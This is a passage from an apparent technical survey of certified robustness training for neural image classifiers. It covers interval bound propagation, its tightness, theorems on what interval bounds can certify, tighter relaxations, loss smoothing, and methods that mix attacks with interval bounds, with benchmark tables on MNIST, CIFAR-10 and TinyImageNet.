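Depth reduces tightness much more. In a linear network with L layers and at least n units in each hidden layer, tightness at initialization is at most τ(n)^⌊L/2⌋. With six layers and 500 units in each hidden layer, that is less than 0.0002. Rescaling the initial weights doesn't change tightness, because it multiplies both radii by the same factor. Shi and colleagues' initialization keeps the boxes from growing from layer to layer, but leaves them just as loose relative to the true ranges.

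IBP training tightens the bounds because its loss includes their radii. If the weights along two paths multiply to 1 and −1, removing both paths leaves every score unchanged and lowers the IBP radius.

Mao, Müller and colleagues prove a version of this for linear networks. Under their conditions, a small gradient descent step on the difference between the IBP loss and the clean loss never loosens the bounds. These conditions are demanding, because all input–output pairs must have the same tightness, and weight changes must have a much smaller relative effect on the true radii than on the IBP radii. The version published in 2024 required the relative effect on the true radii to be at most half as large. A later revision, with proofs in Lean, makes the limit depend on how strongly the outputs respond to the inputs. If the largest true radius at ε = 1 is M, a ratio of 1/(1 + 4M) is small enough,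 which is one fifth for M = 1.

Their experiments show the effect in three-layer convolutional ReLU networks trained on CIFAR-10 at radii from 0.00001 to 0.05. With IBP, tightness rose with the radius until it reached 0.98, while PGD training barely changed it. Clean accuracy fell severely as the bounds became tight. At radii up to 0.005, or about 1.3 grey levels, certified accuracy fell too. The tighter bounds made enough additional proofs possible to outweigh the lost accuracy only at radii of about 0.01 (2.6 grey levels) and above.

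### Why width helps more than depth

τ falls exponentially with depth but only with the square root of width, so training has to remove far fewer cancellations in a wide network than in a deep one. Mao, Müller and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 by measuring how many training images IBP could certify, which shows how well a network fits its training data under IBP's restrictions. Adding layers improved the fit up to seven layers, then made it worse. Tightness fell as depth increased to seven layers and rose again in deeper networks, which suggests that the deeper networks had to give up more flexibility to keep their bounds usable. Widening the seven-layer network from half its usual width to 16 times its usual width kept improving the fit, but by smaller and smaller amounts.

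A layer that is wide enough to represent the images can also be much too narrow to keep their boxes tight, and training cannot easily remove this problem. Suppose that images have d pixel values but vary in only k independent directions. A linear network can compress them into k hidden units and restore them perfectly, but their boxes grow. If the directions are random and d is large, the restored IBP box is about 0.64k times as wide as the original, or almost 13 times as wide for k = 20. Even the smallest possible box around the restored values is then about 3.5 times as wide as the original. With d hidden units, the network can copy every pixel value, and the box does not grow.

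In practice, widening the network recovers little of the lost accuracy. The table shows the effect of doubling the width of the seven-layer network. SABR computes interval bounds for only a small box around an attacked image, and IBP-R adds a weak penalty based on interval bounds to adversarial training.

| Dataset and radius | Method | Clean: usual width | Clean: double width | Certified: usual width | Certified: double width |
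|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 67.93% | 68.06% | 55.85% | 56.18% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP-R | 78.43% | 80.46% | 60.87% | 62.03% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | SABR | 79.24% | 79.89% | 62.84% | 63.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 47.35% | 47.83% | 34.17% | 33.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | SABR | 50.78% | 51.56% | 34.12% | 34.95% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 25.33% | 25.40% | 19.46% | 19.92% |
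| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | SABR | 28.63% | 28.97% | 21.21% | 21.36% |

Greater width slightly lowered IBP's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, although Mao, Müller and colleagues write that it improved certified accuracy in all settings. IBP's clean accuracy rose by less than half a point in every row of their table, while it trailed PGD training by 20 to 30 points. The gains were much larger in a fully connected MNIST network with six hidden layers, which had more to gain because it was small to begin with. At ε = 0.1, going from 100 to 400 units per layer raised that network's clean accuracy from 85.70% to 90.31% and its certified accuracy from 67.71% to 79.89%, while tightness fell from 0.871 to 0.803.

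### Do certified networks need tight bounds?

Mao, Müller and colleagues also compared five training methods on a four-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10. One of them, COLT, runs attacks inside a more precise relaxation and uses no interval bounds. The accuracies for COLT and IBP-R come from earlier papers.

| Method | 2/255: clean | 2/255: τ | 2/255: certified | 8/255: clean | 8/255: τ | 8/255: certified |
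|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 81.2% | 0.001 | none | 69.3% | 0.007 | none |
| COLT | 78.4% | 0.009 | 60.7% | 51.7% | 0.057 | 26.7% |
| IBP-R | 78.2% | 0.033 | 62.0% | 51.4% | 0.124 | 27.9% |
| SABR | 75.6% | 0.182 | 57.7% | 48.2% | 0.950 | 31.2% |
| IBP | 63.0% | 0.803 | 51.3% | 42.2% | 0.977 | 31.0% |

At both radii, the tighter a method's bounds, the lower its clean accuracy. This fits the theory, but a network can be certified without tight interval bounds. At 2/255, the IBP network has by far the tightest bounds but the lowest certified accuracy. The IBP-R network has the highest certified accuracy, although its IBP boxes are about 30 times too wide. Intervals alone would prove little about such a network, but a more precise verifier can still certify it.

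At 8/255, the methods with tight bounds certify more images, by about three to four and a half percentage points. Larger boxes leave more ReLUs undecided, so a complete verifier probably runs out of time more often on a network with loose bounds. IBP has the tightest bounds, but SABR, whose bounds are slightly looser, has about the same certified accuracy and six points more clean accuracy. When Mao, Müller and colleagues shrank SABR's box for the seven-layer network at 2/255, clean and certified accuracy both rose until tightness fell below 0.5.

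Tight bounds also don't guarantee that a network can be certified on many inputs. A network without negative weights has τ = 1 even if it classifies badly, because tightness only measures how close IBP's ranges are to the true ones. The 2024 abstract calls high tightness "neither sufficient nor necessary" for high certified robustness.

The table also suggests that tightness explains more of the accuracy loss at the small radius than at the large one. At 2/255, COLT's clean accuracy is 2.8 points below PGD's, while IBP's is 18.2 points below. At 8/255, COLT is 17.6 points below PGD, about two thirds of IBP's loss, with a tightness of 0.057. From COLT to SABR, tightness rises to 0.950 but clean accuracy falls by only another 3.5 points. Most of the loss at 8/255 therefore appears in networks whose interval bounds are still very loose. This loss may come from being provable by any method, or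 from being more robust than the PGD-trained network, whose true robust accuracy is unknown. The table can't be used to separate these explanations, because it covers one small network and includes some results from papers with different training and verification settings.

### What linear networks leave out

A ReLU network is linear only while no ReLU switches between active and inactive, so Mao, Müller and colleagues measure its tightness separately for each image, using only the paths through units active for that image. The measurement is exact for very small input boxes. In a larger box, some ReLUs may be active for some inputs and inactive for others, and the linear theory ignores the error they add.

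The error seems to be small in the networks that Mao, Müller and colleagues checked. They cite earlier work in which only about 1% of units were undecided at typical radii. For a three-layer MNIST network trained at 0.05, their measure differed from the exact tightness by less than 0.5% up to that radius and by 2.2% at 0.1. On CIFAR-10, it overstated the tightness of an IBP-trained network by about 1.2%. They say the CIFAR-10 check reached a radius of 0.01, which they call "larger" than 8/255, but 0.01 is only about 2.6/255. The check therefore provides little evidence about the larger of the two radii in the tightness table, or about deeper networks.

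A more basic limit is that these theorems cover only the width of the boxes and the weight signs compatible with exact bounds, not accuracy. The link to clean accuracy comes from experiments, in which tightness and accuracy vary together across training methods that also differ in other ways. Linear networks can't show whether exact bounds limit accuracy, because a sufficiently wide one can compute any linear function with exact bounds. Whether ReLU networks face a stricter limit depends on which functions they can represent in a form that interval bounds can certify.

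## Whether the limit lies in the bounds or in the training

Networks trained with IBP might lose clean accuracy because no accurate network has interval bounds tight enough to certify it. Or such networks might exist, but training might fail to find them. Several theorems address the first possibility, and experiments with tighter relaxations address the second.

### Accurate networks with tight interval bounds exist

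Two networks can compute the same function and still have very different interval bounds. One example is the function that is 1 for negative x, falls in a straight line to 0 at x = 1 and stays at 0. One network can compute it as ReLU(1 − ReLU(x)), another as 1 − ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1). If x lies between 0 and 2, the true outputs lie between 0 and 1. IBP returns [0, 1] for the first network but [−1, 2] for the second, because x occurs in two terms there and IBP bounds each term separately.

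Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019), in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*, proved that a suitable network exists for every continuous function f on a closed and bounded set of inputs. For any tolerance δ > 0, they construct a ReLU network such that, for every box B of inputs,

[l + δ, u − δ] ⊆ IBP range for B ⊆ [l − δ, u + δ],

where l and u are the lowest and highest values of f on B, and ⊆ means "lies within". The IBP range therefore extends past the true range by at most δ at either end. A single input is also a box, so the network's ordinary output is never more than δ away from f.

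The construction cuts f into horizontal slices of height δ/2. Each slice is a function that is zero where f lies below the slice, δ/2 where f lies above it, and in between where f passes through it. Adding all the slices to the minimum of f gives back f. A separate subnetwork approximates each slice, using a grid fine enough that f changes by at most δ/2 between neighbouring grid points. Each subnetwork is built from bumps, which are functions that equal 1 on one rectangular block of the grid and fall to 0 before the next grid points. The subnetwork adds up bumps for blocks on which f lies above the slice, clips the sum at 1 and multiplies it by δ/2.

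The clipping keeps the interval bounds tight. If f lies well above the slice throughout an input box, at least one bump equals 1 on the whole box. Overlapping bumps may give the sum a range such as [1, 40], but clipping reduces it to [1, 1]. If f lies well below the slice, every bump is zero. Only two slices at each end of the range can then add width that f does not have, and each is δ/2 high, which gives the total of δ. For example, Baader and colleagues approximate f(x) = 3x − x³ between −2 and 2 with five slices and δ = 1.6. For inputs from −1 to 1, f ranges from −2 to 2 and the IBP range is [−2, 1.2]. The IBP range stops short of 2 because the network only approximates f.

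Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues (2020), in *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks*, extended the theorem to most other activation functions, including the sigmoid and the hyperbolic tangent. They also found a way to build the bump with fewer ReLUs. With m inputs, it needs 4m + 2 instead of the original 10m − 3, or 12,290 instead of 30,717 for a CIFAR-10 image.

The number of bumps is a much bigger problem, because it can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. Even a grid with two positions for each of the 3,072 pixel values has about 10^925 points, and nobody could build a network that large. The theorem doesn't show whether a much smaller network would be enough.

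### No efficient general conversion

Wang and colleagues show that there is very unlikely to be an efficient method for converting every network into an equivalent one with tight interval bounds, which would have allowed accurate, robust networks to be trained by other means and converted afterwards.

The problem is to find the range of a network's output, with an error of at most δ at each end, when the inputs and output all lie between 0 and 1. If δ is at least 1/2, this is trivial, since the single value 1/2 is an acceptable answer for every network. For any smaller δ, it is NP-hard. As in *Reluplex*, the proof encodes a 3-SAT formula in a network, but it also separates the outputs for solvable and unsolvable formulas by a gap. If the formula has a solution, the network's highest output is above 1/2 + δ, and otherwise it is at most 1/2 − δ. An estimate of the maximum with an error of at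 most δ would therefore show whether the formula has a solution. A converted network with tight interval bounds would supply that estimate in one interval pass, so an efficient conversion method would also solve 3-SAT efficiently.

This result is about the worst case, and image classifiers may be easier to convert than networks that encode logical formulas. Certified training also has an easier task than conversion, because it only has to classify the boxes around images correctly, not reproduce a given function on every box.

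### Three points that intervals cannot fully certify

Mirman and colleagues appear to reach the opposite conclusion. They consider three points on a line, with 0 in the positive class and −2 and 2 in the negative class. The sign of the network's output determines the predicted class. Neighbouring points are 2 apart, so a classifier with boundaries at −1 and 1 is robust at each point for every radius below 1. They prove that no ReLU network, whatever its size or shape, lets IBP certify all three points at every radius below 1.

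A very small network that computes 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which equals 1 − |x|, shows the difficulty. Its output is positive exactly between −1 and 1. For a box of radius r around x = 0, the true output range is [1 − r, 1]. IBP allows both ReLUs to equal r at once, although one of them is always zero, and returns [1 − 2r, 1]. It can therefore certify x = 0 only for radii below 0.5, half the true limit. Mirman and colleagues give the example of a deeper network that is robust on the intervals from −3 to −1, −1 to 1 and 1 to 3. IBP gives the same output range, [−1, 1], for all three, so its bounds do not separate the classes.

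Mirman and colleagues' proof covers every ReLU network. If IBP could certify all three points at every radius below 1, the network's output would be positive everywhere between −1 and 1 and negative just outside. Because the output is continuous, it would have to be 0 at both −1 and 1. They show that when a ReLU network has the same output at two different inputs, IBP's range for some smaller box strictly between them includes that output. In the example, IBP returns [0, 1] for the box from −0.5 to 0.5. Any such box lies within some radius below 1 of the middle point, and IBP cannot certify the point at that radius because the range includes 0.

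The cause is again that interval bounds lose the dependencies between values when a network adds them. If two different pairs of numbers have the same sum, so does the pair halfway between them, and this pair lies well inside the smallest box that contains the other two. So a smaller box is enough to include the sum. The rest of the proof extends this argument back through the earlier operations to the input.

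### How the theorems fit together

Both results are correct, because Baader and colleagues choose the tolerance δ first and then build a network for it. In the three-point problem, the output approaches zero near the class boundary, so for any fixed δ there are boxes on which the output comes closer to zero than δ. A network can still get as close to full certification as one likes. Let step(z) = ReLU(1 − ReLU(1 − z)), which leaves values between 0 and 1 unchanged and clips everything else to 0 or 1. Then IBP certifies the network

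step(k(x + 1) + 1/2) − step(k(x − 1) + 1/2) − 1/2

at all three points for every radius below 1 − 1/(4k). With k = 5 the limit is 0.95, and with k = 50 it is 0.995. The network needs ever steeper steps as the limit approaches 1, and no value of k reaches it.

This network has two hidden layers. Mirman and colleagues also prove a stronger limit for networks with only one. Suppose the points lie 2 apart on a line, their classes alternate, and the network must output exactly 1 or −1 at each point. If there are at least ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 points, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up, IBP cannot certify them all at radius α. Nine points are too many at α = 0.5, and 25 are too many at α = 0.1. Yet there is always a network with one hidden layer that is actually robust at these points.

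The limit arises because a ReLU that becomes active at some position on the line stays active from there to one end. Every change of class needs further ReLUs to reverse the slope. Their positive and negative slopes cancel in the output, but IBP adds their absolute values. At one end of the row, the IBP range therefore becomes so wide that it includes both positive and negative values. A second hidden layer can prevent this by clipping each step separately.

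Standard image tests use a fixed radius that is usually much smaller than the distance to the class boundary. Yang and colleagues found that any two CIFAR-10 training images with different labels differ by at least 0.212 in some pixel value. A boundary halfway between the closest pair would be 0.106 from each image, more than three times the radius of 8/255. Some continuous function therefore classifies all the training boxes correctly with a margin, and by Baader and colleagues' theorem there is a network that IBP can certify on all of them. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, the radius is about four fifths of half the distance between the closest pair, so the margin is smaller, and at 0.4 some boxes with different labels overlap.

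The theorem also implies that, for any classifier, there is a network that is just as accurate on the test set and that IBP can certify wherever a complete verifier could certify the original. This follows from choosing δ smaller than the original classifier's smallest margin on the test images it classifies correctly and robustly. The most robust CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench has 93.60% clean accuracy and 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. If its true robust accuracy is close to 75.28%, some network has the same clean accuracy and an IBP-certified accuracy about twice the 35.28% that the retuned IBP network reached.

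Baader and colleagues conclude that if training fails to find such a network, either the network was too small or the optimiser failed. Mirman and colleagues present their theorems as an explanation for the gap between certified and ordinary accuracy. That explanation is doubtful for the standard benchmarks, because the test radii usually stop well before the boundary and the networks have several hidden layers. Intervals alone do not rule out high accuracy on these benchmarks, but the existence proof does not show that a network of practical size could achieve it. The limit could therefore lie in network size as well as in training.

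### Training with tighter bounds

Jovanović and colleagues trained small convolutional networks with five relaxations, checked each network with the relaxation used to train it, and found that tighter relaxations produced less accurate networks. The opposite would be expected, because a tighter relaxation penalises a network less for failures that no real image could cause.

Two of the five, hBox and DeepZ, are new here. hBox treats affine layers exactly and puts a box only around the output of each undecided ReLU. DeepZ encloses each undecided ReLU between two parallel sloping lines. In this test, CROWN-IBP keeps its linear bound to the end of training instead of switching to IBP. The tightness column gives the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius for one ordinarily trained MNIST network, so a higher figure means a tighter relaxation. This measure differs from the ratio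 τ. The other columns show certified accuracy.

| Relaxation | Tightness | MNIST, 0.3 | FashionMNIST, 0.3 | SVHN, 8/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% | 52.0% | 28.9% | 29.0% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% | 47.1% | 23.6% | 20.0% |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | 75.4% | 40.0% | 27.5% | 24.3% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% | 34.0% | 24.5% | 22.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% | 31.5% | 23.4% | out of memory |

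IBP has the loosest bounds of the five methods tested, but training with it gave the best results on all four datasets. On MNIST, the share of images certified was 16.6 percentage points lower with CROWN training than with IBP training. Another method beat IBP in only one test, which used a fully connected network on FashionMNIST, a dataset of small grey pictures of clothing. There, CROWN-IBP did better by 0.7 points.

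Jovanović and colleagues call this the paradox of certified training, because with a perfect optimiser hBox could not certify fewer images than IBP. They prove that if one relaxation is strictly tighter than another, the highest certified accuracy that any weights can reach is at least as high with the tighter one. This is because the weights that are best for the looser relaxation certify the same images under the tighter one, and possibly others. Since hBox is strictly tighter than IBP, its lower certified accuracy shows that training missed better weights. The theorem does not apply to CROWN and IBP, because neither always gives the tighter bound.

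### Jumps and curves in the loss

Jovanović and colleagues blame two properties of the training loss. The first is discontinuity, where a tiny change in a weight can make the bound jump. In a minimal example, the output is ReLU(x + w) + 1, where the input x lies between −1 and 1 and w is the only weight. The ReLU's input ranges from w − 1 to w + 1. For w between −1 and 1, the lowest possible output is 1, and IBP finds it exactly.

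For w at or below zero, CROWN uses the constant zero as its lower line for the ReLU, which gives the correct lower bound of 1. For w just above zero, it switches to the line x + w, and the bound drops suddenly to w, which is almost 0, although the network's true lowest output has not changed. Gradient descent uses only the slope at the current weights, which doesn't show a nearby jump, so it can cross one and end up in a region with worse solutions.

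The bounds from hBox jump when a ReLU stops being undecided. Suppose the same small network has a second output, the difference between two identical copies of the ReLU. This difference is always zero. While w is below 1, hBox bounds each copy with a separate interval and gives a lower bound of −1 − w, which approaches −2 as w approaches 1. At w = 1, both copies are active for every input, so hBox treats them exactly and the bound jumps to 0. Jovanović and colleagues prove that the bounds from IBP and DeepZ have no such jumps.

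The second property, sensitivity, is how complicated the bound is as a function of the weights. If a training step changes the first layer's weights by an amount s in a fixed direction, the limits in IBP and hBox are linear in s until one of them crosses zero at a ReLU. DeepZ and CROWN use lines with slope u/(u − l), where l and u also depend on s. Later layers multiply and add these fractions, so the final bound is a ratio of two polynomials in s. With three affine layers of 100 units each, the degree can be as high as 60,000 for DeepZ and CROWN and 20,100 for CROWN-IBP, compared with 1 for IBP. These are upper limits, and the true functions may be much simpler. But functions of high degree can have many local minima in which gradient descent gets stuck, and measurements during training confirmed that DeepZ's loss was highly sensitive from early on.

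Every relaxation in the table except IBP has at least one of the two problems, which fits the results but does not prove that the problems cause them. Jovanović and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with other starting weights, optimisers and learning rates, and the pattern remained. They also deliberately loosened IBP's bounds. When they widened every range by 2 on each side before each ReLU, certified accuracy on MNIST at ε = 0.3 was 73.4%. They then varied the extra width between 0 and 2 in a sawtooth pattern, which made the bounds always tighter than with the fixed widening but introduced jumps. With one jump for each unit of change in a limit, certified accuracy rose to 78.3%. It was 68.0% with 100 jumps, 24.9% with 300, and 11.3% with 1,000, which is no better than always answering "one".

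This shows that a tighter bound can help or harm, depending on the shape of the loss. However, it does not isolate the effect of the jumps, because adding jumps to the sawtooth also makes it steeper between them. With 1,000 jumps, the limits change 2,001 times as fast as IBP's, and gradients that steep could disrupt training on their own.

Removing the unwanted properties from existing relaxations did not work either. If CROWN always uses the sloping lower line for an undecided ReLU, it no longer switches between lines, but a new jump appears where the ReLU becomes inactive. Removing that jump too makes the relaxation much looser. Both versions produced worse networks than CROWN when used for training, and none of the modifications Jovanović and colleagues tried did better than IBP.

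### Smoothing the loss

Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, left the relaxation alone and smoothed the loss instead. They replace the loss at weights θ with an average over nearby weights:

smoothed loss(θ) = average of L(θ + e), with e drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.

In the example with the single weight w, this turns the jump at zero into a steep but continuous slope, so the gradient near zero shows which side is better. Balauca and colleagues prove that the smoothed loss is continuous and has derivatives of every order if the original loss does not grow too fast. They also show that smoothing makes local minima shallower. On a small network, a σ of 0.000001 left a bad local minimum in CROWN's loss, 0.00005 removed it, and 0.0005 made the loss almost flat.

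Balauca and colleagues cannot compute the average exactly, so they estimate it in two ways. PGPE (policy gradients with parameter-based exploration) compares the loss after adding random noise to the weights with the loss after subtracting the same noise from the original weights. Many such comparisons show which direction lowers the smoothed loss, without using the gradient of the bound. RGS (randomized gradient smoothing) averages the ordinary gradient at a few noisy copies of the weights, which takes far less computing. But, as they acknowledge, this average does not in general equal the gradient of the smoothed loss, because an ordinary gradient contains no information about the height of a jump.

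They first tested PGPE on a three-layer network with only 5,000 to 7,000 weights. The table shows each network's certified accuracy, which they measured with a complete verifier regardless of the training method.

| Dataset and radius | IBP, ordinary training | CROWN, ordinary training | IBP, PGPE | CROWN, PGPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 91.23% | 90.04% | 87.02% | 91.53% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 77.23% | 66.69% | 74.00% | 74.28% |
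| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 37.69% | 36.72% | 34.09% | 38.95% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 25.72% | 22.97% | 21.75% | 22.19% |

With ordinary training, IBP beats CROWN in every row, even though the verifier no longer depends on the relaxation, so the paradox does not come only from how Jovanović and colleagues checked their networks. With PGPE, CROWN beats IBP in every row, as expected if the shape of the loss had been the obstacle. But CROWN with PGPE beats ordinary IBP training only at the two small radii, by 0.3 points on MNIST and 1.3 points on CIFAR-10. At 8/255, PGPE lowered the results for both relaxations.

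PGPE's own weaknesses may explain part of this. Balauca and colleagues used 256 noisy copies of the network per step, which lets PGPE search for improvements in 128 directions, while the network has thousands of weights. Their training runs were also fairly short. Even so, one PGPE run with CROWN on the small MNIST network took 304 processor-hours, and some experiments took more than a week on eight graphics processors.

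PGPE needs no gradient of the bound, so it also allows training with α-CROWN, the version of CROWN that adjusts the slopes of its lower lines. On a network with 1,100 weights, for MNIST at ε = 0.1, ordinary training gave 68.47% certified accuracy with CROWN and 82.46% with IBP. PGPE raised the CROWN result to 85.00%, and switching to α-CROWN added only 0.15 points.

RGS is up to 40 times faster than PGPE, so Balauca and colleagues could train a five-layer network with between 166,000 and 1.2 million weights, depending on the dataset. The next table compares RGS with ordinary IBP training and with MTL-IBP, which minimizes a weighted average of the PGD and IBP losses.

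| Dataset and radius | IBP: clean | IBP: certified | MTL-IBP: clean | MTL-IBP: certified | CROWN with RGS: clean | CROWN with RGS: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 97.94% | 95.82% | 98.74% | 96.25% | 98.97% | 97.15% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 54.92% | 45.36% | 67.03% | 53.81% | 67.88% | 54.91% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 19.55% | 13.92% | 26.92% | 18.07% | 27.84% | 19.73% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 94.95% | 87.71% | 97.08% | 88.68% | 95.79% | 87.04% |
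| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 41.05% | 29.12% | 44.53% | 29.62% | 40.10% | 25.25% |

At the three small radii, CROWN with RGS has the highest clean and certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, it beats IBP by 13 points in clean accuracy and almost 10 in certified accuracy. Smoothing accounts for only a small part of this lead, since CROWN without smoothing reached 65.43% clean and 53.16% certified accuracy on the same network. The paradox therefore does not hold in every setting, because at small radii and with a network of some depth, training with a tighter bound can produce a better network even without smoothing. Balauca and colleagues expect precision to matter more in deeper networks, where IBP's errors build up from layer to layer.

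At the larger radii, tighter bounds still bring no advantage. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the certified accuracy of CROWN with RGS is almost four percentage points lower than IBP's. Starting from an IBP-trained network instead of from scratch closes the gap. The result is 41.66% clean and 29.25% certified accuracy, only slightly better than the IBP network it started from. Balauca and colleagues suspect that a larger radius leaves many more ReLUs undecided, which makes the network much harder to verify, and that CROWN's loss does too little to prevent this. If so, IBP's looseness is useful at large radii because it forces training to produce a network that a verifier can handle, and better optimisation would not remove the need for this.

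The computation required also limits the approach. RGS only doubles the training time of CROWN, but CROWN itself is too slow for the seven-layer network with 17 million weights that most recent work uses. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, a wider five-layer network with 1.25 million weights reached 72.64% clean and 59.34% certified accuracy, better than IBP's 67.49% and 55.99% on the seven-layer network. But in practice, looser bounds that are faster to compute still give better results, because they can be used to train the larger network. MTL-IBP reaches 78.82% clean accuracy on that network and also certifies more images than the five-layer network does.

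### Relaxations that treat several units together

IBP, hBox, DeepZ and CROWN all relax each ReLU separately. Even the tightest relaxation of this kind cannot give exact bounds for any ReLU network that computes the larger of two numbers. Multi-neuron relaxations describe groups of ReLUs together and so keep more of the dependencies between them. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) proves that these relaxations are still inexact for some networks, even when they describe all the units of a layer as precisely as possible.

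Their example has two ReLUs, whose outputs can be (2, 0) or (0, 2) but never (1, 1). Any convex shape that contains the first two points must also contain (1, 1), which lies halfway between them. The next layers add up each output's distance from 1. This sum is at least 1 for every input, but it is 0 at (1, 1), so the relaxation's lower bound is at most 0. The error can be made arbitrarily large by changing the network.

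Mao and colleagues also found that adding a polynomial number of specially designed ReLUs to any ReLU network can make the multi-neuron bounds exact without changing the network's function. No relaxation that treats units separately allows this for every function. Mao and colleagues suggest designing training methods for multi-neuron relaxations as a next step. Balauca and colleagues note that PGPE could already train with such bounds because it needs no gradients, but only on very small networks.

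## Losses that mix interval bounds with attacks

Tighter relaxations tend to make the training loss harder to optimise, so the most successful certified training methods since 2022 have kept IBP and combined it with attacks. The PGD loss usually underestimates the worst loss in the ε-box, while the IBP loss usually overestimates it. These methods train on a value between the two, then check the finished network with a complete verifier.

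The mixed loss lies between the attack's lower bound and the interval upper bound, so it can be below the true worst loss. A low training loss therefore no longer proves that the network is robust on the training images. If the attack misses a failure, as PGD did with the "eight", the mixed loss can be low even though the network misclassifies some image in the box. The final certificate is still sound, because the verifier checks only the finished network, regardless of how it was trained.

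In their study of certified training as a defence against attacks, De Palma and colleagues explain that better complete verifiers motivated this approach, because with them training no longer has to make the interval bounds tight.

### A small box around an attack

*Certified Training* (Müller, Eckert et al., 2022) introduced SABR (small adversarial bounding regions), which applies IBP to only a small part of the ε-box. SABR first runs PGD in the full box and keeps the image with the highest loss. It moves this image towards the original just far enough that a box of radius λε (with λ set between 0 and 1) fits around it without leaving the ε-box. It then passes the small box through the network with IBP and computes the loss from the worst-case logits.

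For example, suppose a pixel has grey level 120, ε is eight levels and λ is 0.25. If the attack moves the pixel to 128, SABR moves the centre of the small box back to 126, so the box runs from 124 to 128. If the attack stops at 123, the centre stays there and the box runs from 121 to 125. With λ = 1, the centre is the original image and SABR becomes IBP. As λ approaches 0, SABR approaches PGD training.

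For a CIFAR-10 image, a box with λ = 0.5 fills about one part in 10^925 of the ε-box's volume. SABR therefore relies on the attack to put the small box where the loss is high.

Shrinking the box reduces the width of the output ranges more than proportionally. Halving the radii that enter an affine layer halves the radii that leave it, but a ReLU can shrink them by more than half. Most units in trained networks are inactive, and a unit that stays inactive throughout the small box adds no width, although it might be active in part of a larger one. Müller and colleagues prove that a ReLU's average output radius grows more than proportionally with its input radius if range centres are more likely to lie a given distance below zero than the same distance above it.

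They also counted active units in networks trained on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. On single images, 26.2% of units were active in the IBP network, 35.9% in the SABR network and 36.5% in the PGD network. When they computed interval bounds for the whole ε-box, 1.2% of units were undecided in the IBP network, 3.7% in the SABR network and 65.5% in the PGD network. SABR thus kept almost as many units active as PGD training but left far fewer undecided for the verifier.

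SABR's loss also conflicts less than IBP's with accuracy on unmodified images. Müller and colleagues compared the gradient of each training loss with the gradient of the loss on unmodified images. The cosine similarity, which is 1 when two gradients point in the same direction, averaged 0.56 for IBP and 0.81 for SABR with λ = 0.05.

In *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, Mao, Müller and colleagues shrank the box that SABR propagates, which has radius λε. At ε = 2/255, clean and certified accuracy both rose until λ fell to about 0.4. In a smaller network, the tightness of the interval bounds depended mainly on λε and much less on ε itself.

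### Intervals first, attacks afterwards

*TAPS* (2023) divides the network instead of the input box. IBP carries the ε-box through the first layers, which gives a range for every unit at the dividing point. PGD then searches this box of hidden values for the point that gives the highest loss in the remaining layers. The loss tends to be too high because the box contains combinations of values that no image in the ε-box can produce, but PGD partly offsets this error because it may miss the worst point in the box.

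To train the first layers, the gradient has to pass from the point PGD found to the bounds of the box. This gradient is not well defined, so TAPS uses a "gradient connector" to supply an artificial one. A variant, STAPS, starts from SABR's small box instead of the full ε-box.

TAPS takes much more computation than IBP or SABR because it runs a separate attack for each class. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) gives formulas for the computation per batch, measured in ordinary training steps. IBP takes the equivalent of 2 training steps, and SABR with eight attack steps takes 10. With ten classes and a dividing point halfway through the network's computation, TAPS with eight attack steps would take 46.

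### Expressive losses

De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, argued that the exact way of combining attacks with intervals matters less than being able to adjust the balance. They call a family of losses expressive if a parameter α between 0 and 1 controls it as follows:

- At α = 0 the loss equals the attack loss, and at α = 1 it equals the IBP loss.
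- For every α in between, the loss lies between these two values.
- The loss changes continuously and increases with α.

SABR meets this definition with α = λ. De Palma and colleagues also constructed three simpler expressive losses. If m_attack stands for the margins on the attacked image, m_IBP for the margins that IBP guarantees, and L for cross-entropy, these are

CC-IBP: L((1 − α) · m_attack + α · m_IBP)

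MTL-IBP: (1 − α) · L(m_attack) + α · L(m_IBP)

Exp-IBP: L(m_attack)^(1 − α) · L(m_IBP)^α.

CC stands for "convex combination", another name for a weighted average. MTL stands for "multi-task learning", with resistance to attacks and provable robustness as the two tasks. Exp-IBP averages the logarithms of the losses. De Palma and colleagues later used it to prevent catastrophic overfitting.

Like CROWN-IBP, CC-IBP averages two margins. Both margins are guaranteed in CROWN-IBP, but one of CC-IBP's comes from a single attacked image, so its average is not guaranteed.

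The two-pixel network from the worked example shows how the parameter changes the loss. Without elision, IBP gives a margin of −0.2. The worst image in the box, (0.6, 0.5), has a margin of 0.2, and PGD finds it easily because the network is linear there. SABR's small box is centred at (0.6 + 0.1λ, 0.5 − 0.1λ), where the margin is 0.2 + 0.4λ. IBP subtracts 0.8λ for the width of the box, which leaves 0.2 − 0.4λ. CC-IBP gives the same margin when α = λ.

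| λ or α | Margin, SABR and CC-IBP | Loss, SABR and CC-IBP | Loss, MTL-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (attack) | 0.2 | 0.598 | 0.598 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.644 | 0.648 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.698 |
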